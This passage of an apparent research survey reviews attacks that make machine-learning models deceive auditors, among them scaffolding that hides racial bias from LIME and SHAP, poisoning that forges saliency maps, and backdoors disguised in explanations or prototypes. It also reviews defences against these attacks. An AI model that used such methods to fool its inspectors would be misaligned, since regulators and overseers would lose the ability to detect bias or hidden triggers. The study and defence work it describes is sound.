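- COMPAS contains records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. The biased rule labelled a defendant high-risk if the defendant was African American.
- Communities and Crime describes 1,994 US communities. The biased rule predicted violent crime from the white share of the population.
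- German Credit contains 1,000 loan applicants. The biased rule used only gender.

On the first two datasets, the harmless rule used one or two artificial features unrelated to race. On German Credit, it used the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table shows how often the biased feature still ranked first in the explanations of test cases.

| Dataset | Features in the harmless rule | LIME | SHAP |
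|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | One | 0% | 16% |
| COMPAS | Two | Almost never | 33% |
| Communities and Crime | One | 0% | 0% |
| Communities and Crime | Two | Almost never | 29% |
| German Credit | One | At most 9% | 15% |

Before the attack, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 for one COMPAS defendant and gave every other feature a weight of zero. After the attack, it gave race a weight of zero and the artificial feature a weight of 0.42.

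The deception was less complete for SHAP. On COMPAS, SHAP still ranked race as the most important feature for about 100 of the 617 test defendants when the harmless rule used one feature, and for about 200 when it used two. These results don't support the statement in the paper's introduction that the explanations flagged the sensitive attribute as important in none of the test cases.

Slack and colleagues say SHAP resisted their two-feature rule because of a property called local accuracy, which requires SHAP's scores to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the background records. The rule gave a positive answer when exactly one of the two features was 1, so neither feature was informative alone, and SHAP spread the scores over several features.

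SHAP's copies are also harder to recognise. When Carmichael and Scheirer repeated the attack in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022), the detector separated real records from LIME's copies with 99% accuracy (averaged over the two groups), but its accuracy for SHAP's copies was between 71% and 85%.

If the detector mistakes a copy for a real record, the model applies the biased rule and the explanation reveals the bias. The opposite error makes the model apply the harmless rule to a real record, where the attacker wanted the biased one. The models aimed at LIME agreed with the biased rule on every test case, but those aimed at SHAP agreed on only 91% of defendants, 80% of loan applicants and 75% of communities.

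The 75% agreement with the biased rule on the communities dataset overstates how often the model used that rule. If the artificial feature was an even coin toss, as in Carmichael and Scheirer's version, the harmless rule would match the biased one half the time by chance. The harmless rule would then have decided about half of the real cases. The perfect result against SHAP on this dataset may therefore come from a model that had lost much of its bias. On the same data, Carmichael and Scheirer's own models agreed with the biased rule on at least 97% of real cases.

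Slack and colleagues also varied the detector's quality on COMPAS, measured by its F1 score. Against LIME, the attack needed a good detector but worked very well once F1 exceeded about 0.8. Against SHAP, race began to drop from the top of the feature rankings at an F1 of about 0.45, but hiding it completely required a very accurate detector.

The attacker needs to know at least roughly which method the auditor will use. Models built to deceive LIME failed against SHAP, while models built to deceive SHAP worked against LIME to varying degrees. The attack on LIME still worked when the auditor used a different distance measure or much narrower neighbourhoods, and the attack on SHAP still worked when the auditor used five or fifteen background clusters instead of ten.

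Noppel classifies scaffolding as a manipulation of a whole system. The attacker needs two rules and a detector, and an auditor with access to the program could find them. The attack therefore suits a company that lets regulators query its model but not inspect it.

### Sampling closer to real data

A detector could not recognise the copies that LIME and SHAP make if they looked like real records. In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) replaced the copying procedures of both methods with data generators, which learn the distribution of the training data and produce new records from it. The title refers to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

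One of their examples is a dataset of house sizes and prices. Ordinary SHAP may give a large house the price of a small one. A good generator has learned that larger houses tend to have higher prices, so it creates data points that fit this pattern.

They tried three generators. The first uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses records and reconstructs them with some variation. The second is a network that samples from bell-shaped clusters fitted to the data, and the third, TreeEnsemble, uses a random forest. They also tested IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by direct sampling, without fitting a linear model.

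Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja assumed an adaptive attacker who had the same generators and could train the detector on the improved copies. They tested nearly every pairing of an explanation generator with an attack generator, using datasets and biased rules from Slack and colleagues. They counted an attack as successful whenever the biased feature did not rank first.

The results depended heavily on the generator and the data:

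- TreeEnsemble and the cluster-based network made LIME considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. The autoencoder made LIME less robust, which the researchers attribute to poorly chosen settings.
- SHAP did best with TreeEnsemble but remained less robust than the improved LIME. It still mixes the input's values with generated ones, and the mixture can be unrealistic even if both sources are realistic.
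- IME was already fairly robust with its ordinary sampling, and TreeEnsemble gave similar results.

Communities and Crime has 100 features, many of them shares of the same population that have to add up to 100%. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the generators failed to reproduce these relationships while the attacker's detector learned them. This is a serious limitation, because a detector needs only one relationship that the generator gets wrong to tell generated data from real data.

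In the COMPAS experiment, the researchers also let the attacker change how certain the detector had to be before the model switched rules. Some settings revealed the bias less often, but the researchers thought it was still often enough to warn a regulator.

How to judge an attack's success depends on the audit. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja argue that a few explanations that escape the deception would be enough to alert an auditor. By that standard, even the original attack on SHAP mostly failed, since race ranked as the most important feature for about 100 COMPAS defendants. The attack on LIME left no such explanations on that dataset. The argument is strongest when the law forbids a model to use a feature at all. If the model may use the feature to some extent, an auditor would also need to know how often it ranks first in an acceptable model.

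On unattacked models, the new sampling hardly changed SHAP and IME explanations, but it changed LIME explanations considerably. An auditor who switches to it may therefore reach different conclusions about these models too. The generators also need training data, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to it.

POMELO, which Noppel and two colleagues published in 2025, applies a similar idea to images. It uses a generative model to produce complete, realistic variants of the image instead of covering patches. It then fits a linear model to the patch-by-patch differences between each variant and the original. Noppel presents it mainly as a remedy for LIME's unrealistic copies. On robustness, he cites related work by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, whose version of SHAP draws on records near the input. According to Carmichael and Scheirer, that version mitigates scaffolding,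 but its effect on explanation quality is unclear.

### Comparing the answers with those for real cases

Carmichael and Scheirer examine the model's decisions for signs of a second rule, without changing LIME or SHAP. Their auditor sees only final decisions, not probabilities, but can run the model on a collection of real records. If the model uses one rule throughout, an altered copy of a record should usually get the same decision as the real records most similar to it. A scaffolded model breaks this pattern because it applies the harmless rule to the copy and the biased rule to those real records.

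For each query, their method finds the nearest real records and separates those that got the same decision from those that got the other one. It summarises the distances to the two groups as $d_{\text{same}}$ and $d_{\text{other}}$, for instance by taking the average, and computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

If neighbours with the same decision are at a distance of 1 and those with the other decision are at 3, the score is 0.75 and the answer looks normal. With the distances reversed, the score is 0.25 and the answer looks suspicious.

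To detect an attack, the auditor compares the areas under the cumulative distributions of scores for the altered copies and for real records. The difference is roughly the drop in the average score from real records to copies. The table gives this drop for the datasets that Slack and colleagues used. Where there are two figures under attack, they are for harmless rules with one and two features.

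| Dataset | LIME, no attack | LIME, attack | SHAP, no attack | SHAP, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 / 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 / 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 / 0.12 |

The drop was larger under attack in every case. With SHAP, any alarm threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separated all the attacked models from the others. With LIME, the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, because the unattacked COMPAS model scored almost as high as the attacked crime models. LIME's copies are so unusual that even an unattacked model's outputs on them look odd. Carmichael and Scheirer found these ranges after seeing all the results. An auditor who had to set a threshold for LIME in advance could easily miss an attack or accuse an honest company.

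The method can also correct an explanation. It discards copies with suspicious answers and draws new ones until enough remain for LIME or SHAP to use. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well the explanations ranked the features the model actually used above the rest. For LIME on COMPAS, this score was 0.31 without an attack. The attack with two harmless features lowered it to 0.10, and the correction restored it to 0.31. Race also returned to the top features in their plots.

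The evidence is less clear for SHAP on Communities and Crime. The attack barely changed the measure, from 0.08 to 0.07, but the correction raised it to 0.19 and 0.30. A correction that only undid the attack should have returned it to about 0.08, so the measure is at best a rough guide on these data.

This kind of audit needs little data. On COMPAS, the scoring worked almost as well with 10% of the training records as with all of them, and the detection results stabilized after about 1,000 altered copies.

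Unlike Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, Carmichael and Scheirer used the attack as Slack and colleagues had published it in their main experiments, without an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker could choose a harmless rule that usually agrees with the biased one, such as one based on a feature closely correlated with race. The copies would then get the same decisions as their neighbours more often, and the explanation would still show the correlated feature instead of race.

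### One network with altered weights

Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) showed in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* that an attacker can mislead LIME by manipulating the model itself. Their attacks, called Makrut, need no second model or separate detector. A regulator who tried to rule out scaffolding by inspecting the model and demanding proof that every answer came from it therefore still could not rely on LIME.

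A single network must use the same weights to make the right predictions, or the attacker's chosen ones, and to answer LIME's queries in a way that produces a false explanation. Makrut exploits the difference between hard and soft labels. Users act on the hard label, which is the predicted class, while LIME fits its linear model to the soft labels, which are the class probabilities. These probabilities can change a good deal without changing any predicted class.

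Suppose a photograph consists of two patches, one with a dog and one with grass. The following probabilities are invented to illustrate the gap:

| Copy | Probability of "dog" | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.95 | Dog |
| Grass greyed out | 0.65 | Dog |
| Dog greyed out | 0.85 | Dog |
| Both greyed out | 0.55 | Dog |

Removing the grass lowers the probability by 0.30, whether or not the dog is visible, while removing the dog lowers it by 0.10. LIME would therefore score the grass three times as high as the dog, although the predicted class is the same for all four copies.

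Hegde and colleagues used this gap for three attacks:

- In one, LIME gives uninformative explanations for the entire model. This denies an auditor any useful result, but the auditor can see that something is wrong and switch to another method.
- In the fairwashing attack, the explanations of an unfair model hide the features that decide its predictions. The aim is the same as in scaffolding, and the explanations look usable, so an auditor has less reason to doubt them.
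- In the backdoor attack, a trigger in the input produces a specific explanation. Only this variant is an explanation-aware backdoor, since the other two affect inputs without a trigger.

Unlike Grad-CAM and the input gradient, LIME runs the network on copies of the image with about half of the patches greyed out, so a trigger that fits inside one patch is missing from about half of the copies. If the trigger greatly raises the probability of the predicted class, the linear model will give the trigger's patch a high score. An attacker can hide the trigger only if the network's probabilities stay similar when the trigger is greyed out, or change in ways that the linear model attributes to other patches.

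The defences by Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja and by Carmichael and Scheirer were designed before Makrut. The neighbour comparison uses only predicted classes, so it would find nothing unusual in the four copies above. Realistic copies would restrict the attacker more, because an accurate network has to classify them correctly, but the attacker could still vary the probability of the correct class, for example between 0.65 and 0.95. An auditor could fit LIME to the predicted classes instead of the probabilities, so that changing only the probabilities would not affect the explanation. In the example, however, every copy has the same class, so both patches would score zero and the explanation would be useless.

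## Attackers who do not control training

An attacker who only supplies training images cannot choose the developer's loss function, and so can influence a saliency map only through images and labels. Data poisoning is an established way to plant an ordinary backdoor, but using it to forge white-box explanations has proved much harder. An attacker can avoid this difficulty by using poisoned data to control the prediction and later altering each input to control the explanation.

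### Poisoning the data around one image

Zhang, Gao and Su (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Outcome Interpretations of Predictive Models*, tried to change the explanation of one chosen test input without changing its classification. The attack has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor.

The attacker makes slightly altered copies of the target input and of training examples from the same class. These copies surround the target in the network's feature space, where the network places inputs that it treats as similar. Training on them therefore strongly affects how the network handles the target. The attacker looks for poison $P$ that minimises

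$$\|h(T;\hat\theta) - r\|^2 + \lambda_1\|P - T\|^2 + \lambda_2\, L(T, c;\hat\theta)$$

Here $T$ is the target input, $r$ the explanation the attacker wants and $c$ the target's class. The middle term keeps the poison close to the target, and the last one preserves the classification. Training on the poisoned data produces the weights $\hat\theta$, so the attacker has to anticipate how the poison will affect them. Zhang and colleagues approximated this effect on several networks with different random starting weights, so that the poison would not depend on one training run.

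They tested the attack on 20,580 photographs of 120 dog breeds and on the medical records of 9,703 older women, with ten targets from each. The explanation methods were the input gradient and CAM, a predecessor of Grad-CAM. For comparison, they made poison by blending the target with training examples whose explanations resembled the wanted one. In the table, the overlap is the share of highlighted features that the forged and wanted explanations have in common. Each cell gives the result for blending first, then for the new attack.

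| Data | Explanation method | Distance from wanted explanation | Overlap with wanted explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Input gradient | 0.79 → 0.57 | 0.05 → 0.22 |
| Dogs | CAM | 0.71 → 0.42 | 0.07 → 0.31 |
| Medical records | Input gradient | 0.87 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.08 |
| Medical records | CAM | 0.79 → 0.50 | 0.17 → 0.40 |

The attack beat blending every time, but the best overlap was only 0.40. In the example photograph, the highlighted region grew towards the area the attacker had chosen, so an analyst might still see much of the real evidence. The paper gives no distances for a network trained without poison, which makes it hard to tell how far the explanations moved. It also gives no accuracy figures to support its claim that the attack preserves classification performance.

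The attacker must know a lot to get this modest result, including the network's architecture and parameters, the explanation method and, before training, the exact target input. The poison typically made up less than 10% of the training data. For the dog photographs, 10% would be about 1,850 images, or twelve times as many as the training set has for an average breed. Zhang and colleagues say the poisoned images look natural, but a search for near-duplicates might find a large cluster of them.

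### Poisoning every training batch

Noppel describes a master's thesis from 2024 that tried to plant an explanation-aware backdoor through the training data alone. A network trains on small groups of images called batches and updates its weights after each one. The experiment altered the images in every batch so that the developer's ordinary loss produced nearly the same update as the attacker's loss, which includes the explanation:

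$$\nabla_\theta L_{CE}(\text{altered batch};\theta_t)\ \text{points the same way as}\ \nabla_\theta L_{\text{attacker}}(\theta_t)$$

If this works at every step $t$, the developer unknowingly repeats the attacker's training run. The labels can all remain correct, but the attacker has to alter all of the training data, which takes a lot of computation.

The attack manipulated explanations in some settings, but Noppel calls it neither efficient nor stable. Changing the batch order or the graphics card model stopped it, and random changes to the training images, which developers often use to improve accuracy, weakened it substantially. This is probably because the attacker fits each batch to the exact weights the network should have at that moment. A new batch order changes those weights, and different graphics cards can round numbers slightly differently, which adds up over many steps. Noppel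 gives no success rates, so it is unclear how well the attack worked even under ideal conditions.

According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), many papers on data poisoning assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. The batch attack even needed to predict the hardware. Research on ordinary backdoors often assumes a much weaker attacker. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), for example, the attacker can change part of a public dataset but has no access to the training procedure, the architecture or the finished model. Neither of the two attacks on white-box explanations works under such strict limits.

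Black-box explanations should be easier to poison, because they depend only on the model's outputs, which ordinary training controls directly. Noppel reports that Hegde and colleagues also carried out their Makrut attacks on LIME by data poisoning alone. They added training examples that looked like the altered copies LIME makes of an input, with matching labels.

### Weakening a backdoor until after release

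An attacker who supplies training data can also make a trigger less conspicuous in saliency maps without forging the maps. In *ReVeil*, Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025) added two kinds of triggered images to the training data. Some had the attacker's label, as in an ordinary backdoor, while others had faint random noise and the correct label. The conflicting labels weakened the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. In five example images, Grad-CAM highlights that had been concentrated on the trigger became more spread out.

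These maps appear to be faithful, because the network did rely less on the trigger. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a larger share of noisy images, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 17.7%. To restore the backdoor, the attacker waits until the model is in use and asks the developer to delete the noisy images, a request that privacy law may allow. Once the developer removes their influence from the model, the success rate is high again. Grad-CAM would presumably highlight the trigger again. The method could therefore get past an inspection before release, but probably not a check of every incoming image.

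### Composite attacks

*Composite Explanation-Aware Attacks* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) combines an ordinary backdoor with a change to each input. The attacker first poisons the training data so that a trigger changes the prediction. Later, the attacker adds the trigger to an image and faintly alters the remaining pixels to control the explanation. As with an explanation-aware backdoor, the objective has one term for the prediction and one for the explanation, but the attacker adjusts the pixels of one image instead of the network's weights.

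The experiments used CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 and a square trigger in the bottom right corner. The poisoned data were copies of 1% of the training images, with the trigger added and labeled "airplane". Training was otherwise normal and included random cropping and mirroring, which sometimes moved the trigger or cut it off. The backdoor still worked, although this kind of variation had badly weakened the batch attack.

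The table shows the results for full disguise, where the attacker wants the map that a clean network produces for the clean image. The third row shows an attack that alters the image without a backdoor.

| Attack | Input gradient: attack success | Input gradient: distance | Grad-CAM: attack success | Grad-CAM: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 99.6% | 0.028 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| Explanation-aware backdoor | 99.9% | 0.023 | 100% | 0.015 |
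| Altered image, no backdoor | 48.5% | 0.015 | 31.0% | 0.005 |
| Composite attack | 100% | 0.006 | 100% | 0.001 |

The success rates count all test images, so a clean network scores 10%. The distances are mean squared errors between maps scaled from 0 to 1. The earlier results for full disguise used a different scaling, so they are not comparable with these. For Grad-CAM, a typical error was about 0.35 with the ordinary backdoor and 0.03 with the composite attack.

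The composite attack thus produced a better disguise than the explanation-aware backdoor, which required full control of training. This is probably because the attacker fits each map separately, whereas an explanation-aware backdoor has to produce all its maps with one set of weights. For Grad-CAM with artificial target maps, however, the explanation-aware backdoor did better. When the target was a square, for example, it came closer (0.047, against 0.073 for the composite attack).

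A composite attacker can also choose a different false map for each image at the time of use. Noppel and Wressnegger tested this by using the clean network's map of another, randomly chosen image as the target. The distances were 0.007 for the input gradient and 0.001 for Grad-CAM.

### How much of the trigger still shows

Noppel and Wressnegger also measured how much of the trigger remained visible in the maps. They tried to move the highlight to the opposite corner of the image, then calculated the share of the trigger's pixels that scored above a threshold. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

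| Threshold | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 100% | 100% | 95% | 60% | 13% |
| Explanation-aware backdoor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Composite attack | 39% | 15% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

The composite attack hid most of the trigger, but less completely than the explanation-aware backdoor. SentiNet cuts out everything above 15% of the map's maximum, so its region would contain part of the trigger on some images. Other false maps left more of the trigger visible than the one that highlighted the opposite corner. Noppel and Wressnegger did not run SentiNet or Februus against composite attacks, so it is not known whether these defences could still detect or disable the trigger.

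The disguise is weakest around the trigger because the attacker cannot alter those pixels without damaging the trigger. Noppel and Wressnegger tested this on clean networks by leaving one quarter of each image unaltered while forging an explanation that shows a square. For Grad-CAM, the error was 0.137 in the unaltered quarter and 0.099 in the opposite quarter. But with an explanation-aware backdoor, the false map appears first near the trigger.

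Even with the ordinary backdoor, the input gradient highlighted little of the trigger, so the attacker had little to hide. Only 25% of the trigger's pixels exceeded the lowest threshold. In the earlier examples by Noppel and colleagues, the gradient clearly highlighted the trigger of an ordinary backdoor, possibly because the attacker controlled the training of those networks.

### Whether the disguise carries over

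Noppel and Wressnegger tested each altered image only on the explanation method it was designed to fool. They did not test whether an image altered to fool Grad-CAM would also fool the input gradient, so a second explanation method might expose the attack. When Heo and colleagues manipulated networks instead of images, the deception sometimes carried over to other explanation methods and sometimes hardly did.

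The disguise did not carry over when images altered for one backdoored network were given to two others with the same architecture and trigger. The trigger still worked on at least 99.8% of images, but in the full disguise test, the Grad-CAM distance rose from 0.001 to 0.107, close to the 0.124 of an undisguised backdoor.

The attacker therefore needs the weights of the network in use, or some other way to compute the change. The attacker could query the network repeatedly, but *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods* notes that existing attacks of this kind usually need many queries and struggle against Grad-CAM. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand altered inputs, might also make the disguise harder to compute. If the disguise fails, the attacker still has an ordinary backdoor, but its trigger may show up in the explanation.

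### What each attacker needs

The last column lists possible warning signs, most of which the experiments did not test as defences.

| Attack | What the attacker must control or know | When the attacker acts | What a defender could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-aware backdoor | The loss, the training data and the weights; later, a patch on the input | During training and at use | A small loss of accuracy, if an honest model is available for comparison |
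| Poison around one input | Part of the data; knowledge of the network, explanation method and target | Before training | Many near-copies of one input |
| Poison in every batch | All the data, their order and the hardware | Before training | Changes throughout the data; different explanations after retraining |
| Weakened backdoor | Part of the data and the right to have it deleted | Before training and after release | Noisy triggered images; a trigger that becomes effective after a deletion |
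| Composite attack | Part of the data, the finished weights and every pixel of the input | Before training and at each use | Mislabelled images with the same patch; traces of the trigger in the map |

A composite attacker needs less control at the start than someone who plants an explanation-aware backdoor, but must compute a new change for every image and get it to the model intact. This would be difficult with a sticker on a real traffic sign, because the camera's angle and distance to the sign keep changing.

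### Which threats are realistic

For a downloaded model, the explanation-aware backdoor is the main concern, because the publisher may have controlled the entire training run. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) assumes such a publisher and a user who has some clean test data but no trusted model for comparison. Public weights also help a composite attacker, who can poison an honest publisher's data, then download the finished model and compute disguises on it.

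A contractor hired to train a model has the same power as a malicious publisher, and the client may also reveal which explanation method it plans to use. A client who receives the training data can train a second network and compare the two. Retraining would remove a backdoor that exists only in the contractor's weights or loss, but not one that is also in the data.

When a model is trained on scraped data, an ordinary backdoor is a more realistic threat than a disguised one. Alam and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, which trains facial recognition software on public photographs and supplies it to law enforcement. An outsider could post poisoned photographs but would normally lack the access to the model needed to compute a disguise. Attacks that use only poisoned data to manipulate white-box explanations need too much knowledge or control to be practical here, but poisoning LIME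 looks more feasible.

Federated learning falls between these cases. Participants train on their own data and send the results to a server, which combines them. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) considers a system in which participants also send summaries of their explanations. A malicious participant could send false summaries to distort the shared explanation while keeping accuracy within acceptable limits. This attacker can fully inspect a local model but can only query the global one.

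Noppel leaves applying these attack scenarios to real-world systems for future work. The evidence for composite attacks comes from one small network architecture and one dataset of small images. It is also uncertain how much of the training data an attacker must poison, because Noppel and Wressnegger did not test whether less than one percent would be enough. One percent is 500 images in CIFAR-10's training data, but it would be a million in a scraped collection of 100 million.

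## Models that supply their own explanations

Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP explain a prediction after the model has made it, and attackers exploit this separation between prediction and explanation. Some researchers therefore prefer models that compute the prediction from the explanation. Such a model first turns the input into a list of items a person can understand, then calculates its answer from that list alone. The list serves as the explanation, so the explanation cannot contradict the calculation.

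Many researchers expect these "intrinsically interpretable" models to be safer than ordinary networks with explanations added afterwards. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested this expectation on prototype networks, the most popular such design for images.

### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares parts of an image with examples stored from training. ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, popularized the idea with the phrase "this looks like that". For instance, the network might classify a photograph as a woodpecker because the bird's head looks like a woodpecker's head in a training photograph.

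The calculation has three steps. An ordinary deep network $f$ turns the parts of the image into lists of numbers $z$, called features. A second step $g$ measures how similar these features are to those of each prototype, and a final layer $h$ adds up the similarities with a weight for each class:

$$x \xrightarrow{\ f\ } z \xrightarrow{\ g\ } p \xrightarrow{\ h\ } \hat y$$

Suppose a network for skin lesions has two prototypes. One resembles a ragged dark edge and adds up to 4 points to the "malignant" score. The other resembles an even brown surface and adds up to 5 points to "benign". A lesion matches them with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 (all these numbers are invented):

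$$\text{malignant: } 4 \times 0.9 = 3.6 \qquad\qquad \text{benign: } 5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

The analyst can see which part of the lesion matched which prototype, read the similarities and weights, and redo the sum. But the similarities come from $f$, which is as opaque as any other deep network. Two patches with similar features may look quite different to a person.

### Bird species explained with cars

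Baniecki and Biecek first showed that a prototype's appearance can have little effect on accuracy. They used ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, to identify bird species. Its training normally replaces each prototype with the closest patch from the training photographs, so that the network can display the prototype as a picture. They instead took the patches from two other sets of photographs, one of 13 bird species missing from the training data and one of cars, and then retrained the network. The table gives accuracy on the original bird photographs.

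| Transformer | Original prototypes | Other birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With car prototypes, the CaiT network's accuracy was just below the 85.8% that ProtoViT's developers had reported for it. In one explanation, the eye of a least auklet (a small seabird) matched a car headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4.

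The replacement procedure chose the car patches whose features were closest to the original prototypes, so the network's calculation may have changed much less than the pictures did. An analyst would probably question a headlight shown as a prototype, but might accept a bird of the wrong species. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people who see two matching pictures tend to come up with their own reason for the match.

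### A backdoor in a prototype network

Baniecki and Biecek used PIP-Net for the backdoor, a prototype network that skips the replacement step and so is not open to the car manipulation. They used two datasets, one of photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions and the other of normal and abnormal bone X-rays. The trigger was one of four small patches, placed in a random corner of the image, and it reversed the diagnosis.

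As with forged saliency maps, the attacker fine-tunes an honestly trained network to control both the prediction and the explanation. In a disguise attack, the features of a triggered image must stay close to those the original network computes for the clean image. A red-herring attack drops this requirement, so the explanation can show different evidence for the false diagnosis.

In a prototype network, however, the disguise can never be complete. If every similarity stayed the same, the final layer would give the same answer, so the trigger has to change at least one of them. In the invented example, it could raise the similarity to the even brown surface from 0.1 to 0.9:

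$$\text{malignant: } 4 \times 0.9 = 3.6 \qquad\qquad \text{benign: } 5 \times 0.9 = 4.5$$

The analyst still sees the ragged edge, along with one plausible reason to call the lesion benign. Baniecki and Biecek show a real case in which the prediction changed mainly because the trigger introduced a single plausible prototype.

PIP-Net can also show the evidence for the class it rejected, and that evidence might point to the trigger. The researchers therefore trained the network to disguise the explanations for both classes at once.

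The next table gives the clean accuracy before and after each attack, and the share of triggered images whose prediction changed.

| Images and network | Disguise: clean accuracy | Disguise: predictions changed | Red herring: clean accuracy | Red herring: predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 86.3% → 84.3% | 87.8% | 86.3% → 85.8% | 89.1% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 87.3% → 82.5% | 81.6% | 87.0% → 85.8% | 90.5% |
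| Skin, ConvNeXt-T | 87.6% → 87.5% | 91.0% | 87.6% → 87.6% | 97.3% |
| X-rays, ResNet-18 | 81.2% → 76.7% | 77.1% | 81.2% → 74.8% | 77.9% |
| X-rays, ResNet-50 | 82.2% → 76.9% | 74.6% | 82.2% → 79.5% | 84.5% |
| X-rays, ConvNeXt-T | 82.6% → 80.2% | 83.6% | 82.6% → 82.2% | 95.8% |

These attacks succeeded less often than those of Noppel and colleagues, whose success rates reached almost 100%. The task was harder, partly because the trigger varied in appearance and position. The network also had to reverse the diagnosis instead of always giving the same one, so it still had to recognise the lesion or the fracture. Baniecki and Biecek report accuracy losses of up to 5 points, but the largest loss in their results is 6.4 points. On ConvNeXt-T, the most recent of the three networks, the red herring barely reduced accuracy.

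To judge the explanations, the researchers measured how far the features had moved from those of the honest network. Adding the trigger increased this distance by a factor of 1.3 on average in the disguise attack and by a factor of 26 in the red herring attack. The training therefore did what the attacker wanted, but these factors do not measure how often an analyst would have seen the trigger. In the printed examples, the disguise attack usually hides the trigger from the explanation. Where it failed, typically for one particular corner or one of the four patches, the network highlighted the trigger as a reason for its prediction.

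Inspecting all the prototypes before release would not reveal the backdoor, because the images used to display them contain no triggers. As a further safeguard, PIP-Net is designed to abstain when an image matches none of its prototypes, but this did not work in these experiments. The medical networks classified about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained.

### Named concepts

Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models for uses where security matters. Such a model also computes its answer from an intermediate list, but the items are named concepts that people have labelled in the training images. For example, they might label a skin lesion as having an irregular border but not several colours. An attacker has no prototype pictures to swap, and analysts can check a named concept against the image more easily than they can check a heat map.

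The researchers did not test this remedy. *CAT* (2024) had already presented a backdoor attack on concept bottleneck models, though the researchers wrote that nobody had yet studied such attacks. In *CAT*, the attacker alters the concept labels in the training data so that a certain combination of concepts makes the model predict the attacker's chosen class. *Guarding the Gate* (2024) then presented a defence, ConceptGuard.

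CAT's attack works because the model learns to predict classes from concepts, and so can learn a false connection between them. Using the backdoor is harder because the attacker needs an image that makes the model report exactly the right concepts, which *CAT* lists among the main unsolved difficulties. According to *Guarding the Gate*, the trigger consists of the least relevant concepts, which might look odd to an analyst who read the list.

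### Concepts with fixed rules

In a neuro-symbolic classifier, a network identifies the concepts in the input, and a fixed set of logical rules, rather than a learned final step, derives the answer from them. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) tested whether such rules stop backdoors, using DeepProbLog, a widely used system of this type.

In their simplest task, the input is a picture of a handwritten digit together with a known number $c$, and the answer is the sum. The network gives each possible digit $z$ a probability, and the rules add up the probabilities of all digits that produce a given sum $y$:

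$$P(y \mid x, c) = \sum_{z=0}^{9} p(z \mid x)\,\big[\,y = z + c\,\big]$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If the picture shows a 5 and $c$ is 8, the answer should be 13. An attacker who cannot change the rules or $c$ can get a different sum only by making the network misread the digit. If the network reads the 5 as a 7, the rules correctly derive 15 from 7 and 8.

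The attacker in these experiments supplied training data, adding a trigger and a false final answer to 10% of the examples, but had no control over training. For comparison, Corallo and colleagues trained an ordinary network with the same image-processing layers and a learned final layer in place of the rules.

Suppose the attacker wants every triggered picture to give a sum of 13. A trigger that makes the network read a 5 produces 13 only when $c$ is 8, which is about one time in ten, and no other digit does better. Corallo and colleagues call this ceiling the reachability of the target $y_t$:

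$$\mathcal{R}(y_t) = \max_{z}\ \Pr_{c}\big[\text{the rules derive } y_t \text{ from } z \text{ and } c\big]$$

They also tested multiplication, a clothing task and a driving task. In the clothing task, the network identifies an item in a photograph, and the rules allow only items that suit the same season as a second, known item and are worn on a different part of the body. In the driving task, the network outputs 21 yes-or-no facts about a traffic scene, and the rules use them to determine what the car should do. The table shows the attack success rates for a simple patch trigger, averaged over five runs.

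| Task | Attacker's target | Ordinary network | Network with rules | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13 | 99.9% | 10.1% | 10.5% |
| Multiplication | 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 24 | 80.7% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 59.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Clothing | Ankle boot | 99.9% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| Clothing | Bag | 99.9% | 81.6% | 81.2% |
| Driving | Forward | 97.9% | 97.3% | 100% |
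| Driving | Forward and stop | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

The success rate against the rules closely follows how reachable the target output is. Two single digits cannot multiply to 13, while a trigger that the network classifies as 0 always gives a product of 0. Results for the ordinary network (59.9%) varied widely across the five runs, probably because the backdoor failed in two of them.

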